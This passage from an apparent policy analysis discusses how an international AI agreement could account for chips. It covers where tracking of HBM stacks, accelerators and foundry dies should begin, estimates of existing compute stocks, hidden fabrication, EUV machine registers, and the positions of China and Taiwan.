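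Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also ask which stages to govern, but they mean stages such as training and deployment, not steps in chip production. Some of their reasoning applies to chip production too. Rules at early stages affect every later stage but are blunt, and each later stage offers another chance to check the earlier ones. They also suggest that states could begin with the most advanced chips and widen the scope later. They consider it a political question how much hardware can safely be left out, because even if an agreement verified 80% of a country's hardware perfectly, its rivals might still find the other 20% unacceptable.

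### A model rule

Under the draft below, full accounts begin at two points, the finished stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaged accelerator, while foundries only file reports. HBM goes almost entirely into AI hardware, comes mostly from three companies and already carries serial numbers, so keeping full accounts of it would take little extra work. Foundries are exempt from full accounts because most of their entries would be for phone and PC chips.

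> *Objects.* A memory stack is any stack of memory dies with a bandwidth above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. An accelerator is any processor packaged with a memory stack, or any other processor with a US performance score of 4,800 or more.

Both numbers come from US export law. An H100 scores 15,824 under MIRI's definition, so the second threshold is about 30% of an H100's score. The test depends on what the component can do, regardless of what its designer intended. Any processor packaged with a memory stack counts, however slow, so that no memory goes uncounted. A designer might put several processors on one board, each scoring 4,700, just under the threshold, so the annex should add up the scores of all the processors on a board.

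> *Opening and closing.* A stack enters the account when it passes its maker's final test. An accelerator enters when a plant joins its processor to a stack. An accelerator without a stack enters when it runs at full speed or leaves the plant, whichever comes first. An entry closes only when inspectors certify that the item has been destroyed.

These events are production steps, so a company such as Samsung, which makes both memory and logic dies, could not delay an entry by keeping everything in-house. A memory maker could still hold stacks back from final test and divert them untested. To discourage this, it should report its untested stacks each month, and inspectors should compare its total number of stacks with the number of base dies it received. The rule for closing an entry follows MIRI's draft, which treats a broken chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.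 A stack's entry stays open after packaging and is linked to the accelerator that contains the stack.

> *Imports.* A member state records every stack and accelerator that arrives from outside the account, including those inside boards and servers.

Without this clause, a state could buy finished servers from a non-member without having to declare them. Paragraph 34 of the IAEA's model agreement closes the same gap for uranium. The sender and the receiver would each record any transfer between members. MIRI's draft goes further by requiring 14 days' notice and approval for every planned transfer. That seems excessive for plants that ship the same product to the same customer every day, and a standing approval for regular routes would probably be enough.

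> *Reports from upstream.* Each foundry with a line at 16/14 nanometres or below reports monthly how many good logic dies it shipped, by design and recipient, and how many it held at month's end. Recipients report what they received and held. If these reports are inconsistent with the memory account, full accountancy applies to the foundry's large dies until someone explains the difference.

A foundry would not have to reveal its yield or its customers' layouts. It would count a transfer to its own packaging line as a shipment and include stored dies in its monthly figures. Small dies could be exempt, as the Semiconductor Industry Association requested for the US rule. MIRI's definition of an advanced chip extends back to 28 nanometres. Using that definition would make it harder to avoid reporting by using older chips, but many more plants would have to report.

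The last sentence of the clause matters most, because a reporting duty with no consequences would leave foundries in roughly the same position as uranium mills today. It needs a tight tolerance, since the 12,600 hidden dies in the H100 example were 2.9% of the declared total and would have fallen within a tolerance of 3%. Even a 1% tolerance would let 4,284 dies go undetected.

> *Consumer products.* A processor on a consumer graphics card is exempt while it stays on that card with its original memory. Manufacturers report total sales by country and every bulk order. The exemption ends when the cards in one place exceed the limit for undeclared clusters.

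Some exemption is unavoidable, because Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card, exceeds the 4,800 threshold. Harack and colleagues say that including consumer processors would bring a "staggering number" of chips into scope, and they doubt that these chips will play a key role in the largest models. The exemption has to apply to the finished card rather than the die, because the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same die design. Under MIRI's memory limit, 41 RTX 5090s in one place would need a declaration, as would 27 of the RTX 4090s that Chinese workshops rebuild with 48 GB each.

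Those workshops won't volunteer the information, so the clause depends on sellers reporting bulk orders. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone who pools consumer hardware on a large scale. That is plausible for 10,000 cards but much less so for 50.

> *Revision.* The numbers are in a public annex. A technical panel reviews them every year and whenever a new kind of product reaches the market. The panel can make an urgent change immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the members approve it. A change does not remove items already in the account.

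The 30-day period comes from Article III of MIRI's draft, which lets the head of the technical body change training thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research without waiting for approval. The head cannot change the definition of an AI chip this way, so either the United States or China could block a change indefinitely. The omission is odd because a new chip design could reach the market faster than diplomats could agree on an annex.

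Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a regular expert panel for their limits on training runs. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. The same method would suit the hardware test. Publishing the annex would avoid the trouble that the IAEA's internal policy papers caused.

The performance threshold may need to rise as ordinary gaming chips get faster, and the cluster limit may need to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, in two years 16 H100s could do what takes 144 today. MIRI's draft would restrict research on algorithms to slow this progress, but an agreement without such restrictions would have to revise its cluster limit often.

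When the panel lowers a threshold, some existing hardware will qualify for the first time. Owners will need time to declare it, and the 120 days that MIRI allows for the first register of clusters seems a reasonable model.

### An early start or a late one

Full accounts at the foundry would give a more complete record than the model rule, especially if someone diverted wafers and had a private source of memory.

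Chipmakers would object to the intrusion. Harack and colleagues expect the leading companies to be extremely protective of the secrets behind their competitive advantage. Their prediction is about checks for hidden flaws in a chip, which would reveal far more than a count of dies. But even a count requires someone to see the scrap and the machine logs.

A foundry account can't rely on inspectors at the gate, because two hundred wafers in their carriers weigh about 60 kilograms and would fit in a car. Gate inspections worked under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because missiles are big. For thirteen years, that treaty let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

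The burden on ordinary chips is easier to reduce. Foundries already keep most of the records, small dies can be exempted, and inspectors can check samples. The remaining burden is inspectors' time, most of which would go to products unrelated to AI. Starting the count at the foundry would make sense only if the extra losses it revealed were worth that time, and with memory accounts already in place, there may not be many such losses.

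Consent is harder to get, because a few governments could each make an early start unworkable. If Taiwan refused, a foundry account would miss most of the world's accelerators. The Secure Chips proposal uses this concentration to its advantage, since only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively. It would deny advanced chips to states that don't meet its safety standards. It concedes that critics may call this unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but answers that excluded states could regain access by complying.

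Taiwan's participation would have a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips. But TSMC's plants matter far more to Taiwan's economy than its reactors do, and China would help run the inspectorate, so Taiwan might reasonably insist that nobody can close a plant by veto. The model rule would require less of Taiwan, because foundries would only have to send reports as long as the numbers matched. Taiwan would still have to consent, though, because TSMC's packaging lines would need full accounts.

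Starting the count late, at server assembly, avoids most of these disputes and covers the part of the chain where the largest known smuggling cases occurred. But it would demand a lot of inspectors, as the Super Micro case shows. According to Avellar, the indictment alleges that the conspirators set up non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, and that the replicas carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only compared the stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

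Avellar recommends testing whether the equipment works and examining the labels for tampering. With accounts from packaging onwards, an inspector could also read the die codes from the running machines and compare them with the packaging plant's records. US officials don't have such a baseline, since their records show cumulative shipments to a buyer, not what should be in the building today. Avellar also considers it infeasible to trace every chip through the many small resellers, so starting the accounts late in the chain would mean relying entirely on the part that is hardest to follow.

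The case for starting the count at the foundry is strongest where one government can influence both the foundry and the memory maker. China is building its own HBM industry alongside its foundries, and a government that controlled both could make the figures for dies and stacks agree. The rule could therefore require full foundry accounts in any state that also makes HBM. That wording is neutral, but it would also apply to South Korea and possibly the United States, and both would have to accept it for their own plants before they could expect China to do the same.

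### Signs that the starting point is failing

A badly chosen starting point can produce perfectly balanced books, so the inspectorate would have to look for trouble outside them. Several patterns should prompt a review:

- Police or customs officers seize accelerators with codes that no account contains. Hardware is then bypassing the starting point, and the die codes may show where.
- Memory use keeps exceeding what the declared dies can explain. A single bad month may be a timing error, but a gap that always runs in the same direction probably isn't.
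- Stocks of loose dies grow faster than packaging output. The dies may simply be waiting for memory, but they are also what a secret packaging line would need.
- New products score just below the threshold, or a growing share of AI computing comes from designs without HBM. The technical test then needs revision, even if the stage is right.
- Sales of exempt gaming cards rise in a country where few people seem to be buying them for games.
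- Inspectors spend most of their time on items that turn out to be irrelevant. The account then starts too early, or its exemptions are too narrow.

Dummy servers with convincing serial numbers call for a different response: more frequent visits and better tests at the data centres.

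## Existing stocks, undeclared plants and states outside the agreement

The model rule opens an entry when a plant finishes a memory stack or an accelerator. It therefore misses any that were finished before the agreement took effect, made in undeclared plants, or made in countries that never join.

### What already exists

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running, assuming a chip goes into operation three months after its sale.

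Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach 66 million by the end of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate instead, it would reach 50 million by the same date.

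Production estimates fit the lower figure better. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity. If each Huawei chip equals half an H100, as the newest does, Nvidia's output is about 19 million H100-equivalents. The Google accelerators that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone add 2 million (Josh You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). With Amazon and AMD included, the year's additions are probably near 30 million.

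The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are too rough to serve as an opening inventory. Most of the ranges span a factor of about two, and the database leaves out smaller makers and doesn't subtract retired chips. A 1% error in a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would be 500,000, enough for a hundred of the 5,000-H100 sites that worried Scher and Thiergart.

Chips made before the agreement would also matter for years. If total computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, they would still provide 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production. Under a tight cap, the older chips would provide most of the capacity for much longer.

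Loose dies and memory stacks are harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM limited AI chip production in 2025 but logic dies did not, so dies could have piled up. A state that expected an agreement could also stockpile deliberately. Chinese buyers apparently did this with HBM in the few weeks before the US controls applied, and treaty negotiations would give a state much more time. Members should therefore declare their loose dies and stacks on the first day, along with all those they received in, say, the previous two years, so that inspectors could look for unusual purchases.

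### The opening declaration

Paragraph 62 of the IAEA's model nuclear safeguards agreement requires a state to submit an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the state's agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds its inventory from this report and sends inspectors to verify it.

Inspectors can easily count what is on such a list, but finding what the state left off is much harder. In 1992, North Korea's first declaration described a single operation to separate plutonium, but the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several. Accelerators carry no chemical trace of how many others a plant made. But they are better documented than plutonium, because most countries buy theirs from foreign companies. Designers and packaging plants could give inspectors the die codes of every accelerator they have shipped.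 Any code that no member declares would belong to an accelerator that is hidden, lost, scrapped or exempt.

Chips that owners scrapped before the agreement would look the same as hidden ones in this comparison. But most of the stock is new. At the growth rates above, chips more than two years old would make up only 9–16% of all capacity ever sold.

MIRI's draft gives members 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Members update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres would mostly stay where they are. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely.

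This is narrower than a nuclear initial report because it covers only clusters. HBM stacks in a warehouse would not appear in it, and bare dies probably wouldn't either. The deadline is also doubtful, since an appendix to the same document expects the smallest clusters to take about two years:

| Cluster size (H100s) | When MIRI expects registration | Time to reach the training ban | Can satellites help foreign inspectors? |
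|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Yes |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Somewhat |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | No |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | No |

The third column shows how long each cluster would need for 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training. If a cluster of 100 or 1,000 H100s started a banned run on the first day, it would have to be registered shortly before the run finished. But if the owner of ten hidden clusters of 100 linked them, the run could finish in 12 days, long before day 100.

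Under the treaty text, a country would be in breach if, after 120 days, it had not found clusters that MIRI expects to take two years to find. Setting a separate deadline for each cluster size would solve this. MIRI considers this option but notes that it might give states more opportunity to hide chips.

The largest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI already tracks them by name, including an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle that had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. For clusters of 100 or fewer, foreign inspectors would depend mainly on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence about the black market. Domestic police could also pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, and governments could offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site.

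MIRI proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Finding loose parts would also require records from foundries and memory makers, which MIRI doesn't mention. Sales records also put smuggled chips in the wrong country. An amnesty for owners who bought hardware in breach of export controls would remove one reason to hide it.

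Legal exports to China are easier to list. Since January 2026, the US government has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would allow sales of just under a million H200s. Each chip must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on its way from Taiwan, so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. The laboratory could also record every die code. But Tang and Tran warn that it is very hard to verify who uses a chip once it is in China.

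### How small could a secret plant be?

Suppose a state wants to make 10,000 accelerators a year in secret, each with two logic dies and eight memory stacks of twelve layers. At the yield assumed earlier for Nvidia's B200, it needs about 520 logic wafers. The stacks contain 960,000 memory dies. If each die covers 120 square millimetres and half of the dies made end up in working stacks, the state needs about 3,600 memory wafers. Packaging takes another 1,000 interposer wafers.

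The logic wafers come to only ten a week. A commercial foundry is enormous because it has to make chips cheaply and in large numbers, but a state that didn't care about cost could use a pilot line with one or two of each machine. Satellites would be much less likely to detect it. The state would still need the machines and people who could run them, and these are probably better to look for than the building.

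Secret HBM production could be hidden in an ordinary memory plant. A plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month can process 3,600 in about a day. The plant would need extra equipment to make the vertical connections and stack the dies, so an agreement could require operators to declare such equipment at every memory plant, even those they say make no HBM.

Packaging is easier still to hide, and a small computer firm can assemble servers almost anywhere.

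### Tracking the machines

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes, are the obvious machines to track. Each weighs well over 100 tonnes, only a few hundred exist, and their owners depend on ASML for parts and service. ASML's delivery and service records would therefore make a nearly complete register, and inspectors could visit every machine.

One missing EUV machine would be enough for the secret plant. If each wafer needed 15 EUV exposures and the machine made 150 exposures an hour, it would finish the year's 520 wafers in 52 hours. A declared foundry could also spare a machine for that long, so inspectors would still need the machine logs.

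MIRI's draft goes beyond a register by requiring the Executive Council to approve every transfer of AI chip-making equipment, even between members. The Council would first judge whether the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. MIRI argues that chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join, build a supply chain, and then withdraw and keep the factories.

That is a good argument for controlling a country's first advanced production line, but a weaker one for controlling routine purchases. The draft's definition includes machines for testing and packaging, so either the United States or China could block a replacement tester at a TSMC plant. Members could instead record every transfer of lithography equipment and require approval only when it goes to a new site.

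An EUV register would miss some kinds of production. SMIC makes Huawei's logic dies with older deep ultraviolet machines, which print the finest layers in several exposures. ASML and Nikon sell such machines, and foundries around the world use them for ordinary chips. Memory makers can also produce HBM without EUV, and packaging doesn't need it. Tracking EUV machines would keep a secret plant from making the most efficient chips, but a state could still make less efficient ones.

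It is cheap enough to be worth doing anyway. ASML's monopoly may not last, but Somala and Bye think China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### China's own supply chain

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC is its foundry. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC can't fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can, so Huawei makes up for some of the difference with larger packages and systems, including a planned system that connects 8,192 accelerators. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

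Around then, Huawei plans to start stacking logic dies in its Ascend chips. Each accelerator would contain more dies, so inspectors who compare die counts with memory would need to know the new ratio.

Memory is the least transparent part of the chain. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei ships HBM without naming its source. This makes the forecast of 2 million CXMT stacks for 2026 look optimistic. If Huawei's 1.5 million chips used four stacks each, they would need 6 million stacks. Some could come from old stockpiles, smugglers or a plant that Huawei hasn't disclosed, and an opening inventory in China would have to establish which.

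Chinese makers don't publish their HBM yields, and a new producer's yield can change quickly because losses compound with each layer. If 95% of bonds succeed, only 66% of eight-layer stacks work, but if 98% succeed, 85% of stacks work. A plant that improved this much but kept reporting its old yield could hide more than a fifth of its working stacks.

Since 2022, about 10% of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China's share is about 18% by number of chips. A treaty that limited the number of chips instead of their capacity would therefore be considerably harder on China.

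### With China and without it

If China joins the agreement, full accounts there should begin at the foundry, because one government could influence the figures for both dies and memory, and the source of much of the memory is unclear. Foundry accounts would probably also cost less, because SMIC has much less capacity for advanced chips than TSMC and fewer irrelevant wafers to record.

If China stays out of the agreement, nobody can inspect its plants, so the members have to concentrate on what crosses the border. HBM matters most because Huawei lacks it. Loose dies matter nearly as much, as the Sophgo case showed. Members could keep the later starting point for dies they package themselves but open a full entry at the foundry for any die sent unpackaged to a non-member. The rule would have to cover all non-members, not just China, because otherwise a front company could order from a third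 country.

Even perfect border records would leave out China's own production. Huawei's 1.5 million chips a year would equal about 750,000 H100s if they were all Ascend 950s, enough for 150 of the 5,000-H100 sites. That is small next to Nvidia's output but far too much to leave uncounted under an agreement meant to detect clusters of 16.

MIRI therefore considers both China and the United States essential. Its draft agreement encourages countries to join by having members refuse, by default, to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders. This would put less pressure on China than on most countries, because China has its own chip industry and US controls already restrict its access to the best equipment. But if China stayed out, it would still lose legal access to the H200, which is faster than any chip Huawei makes.

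### Taiwan

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, which let Epoch AI trace them through customs records, according to 何. If Taiwan refused to take part, other governments could still estimate its total exports this way, but they would have no reliable packaging accounts.

Taiwan's nuclear safeguards agreement with the IAEA and the United States dates from December 1971, weeks after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. Inspections have continued since, although most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. For chips, MIRI suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the new agreement's principles and accept routine and challenge inspections.

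Chips would be more difficult because Beijing would help run the chip inspectorate from the beginning, whereas it did not join the IAEA until 1984, when the nuclear arrangement was already twelve years old. Taiwan would have good reason to worry about Chinese inspectors inside TSMC. It could ask for the right to refuse individual inspectors, which states have under the IAEA's model agreement, and for limits on which staff see production data. It would be in a strong position to get both, because the other parties need its plants.

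The agreement could avoid some of the dispute over Taiwan's status by listing the plants it covers by name and address. Inspectors would then know where to go without the text having to specify which country each plant is in.
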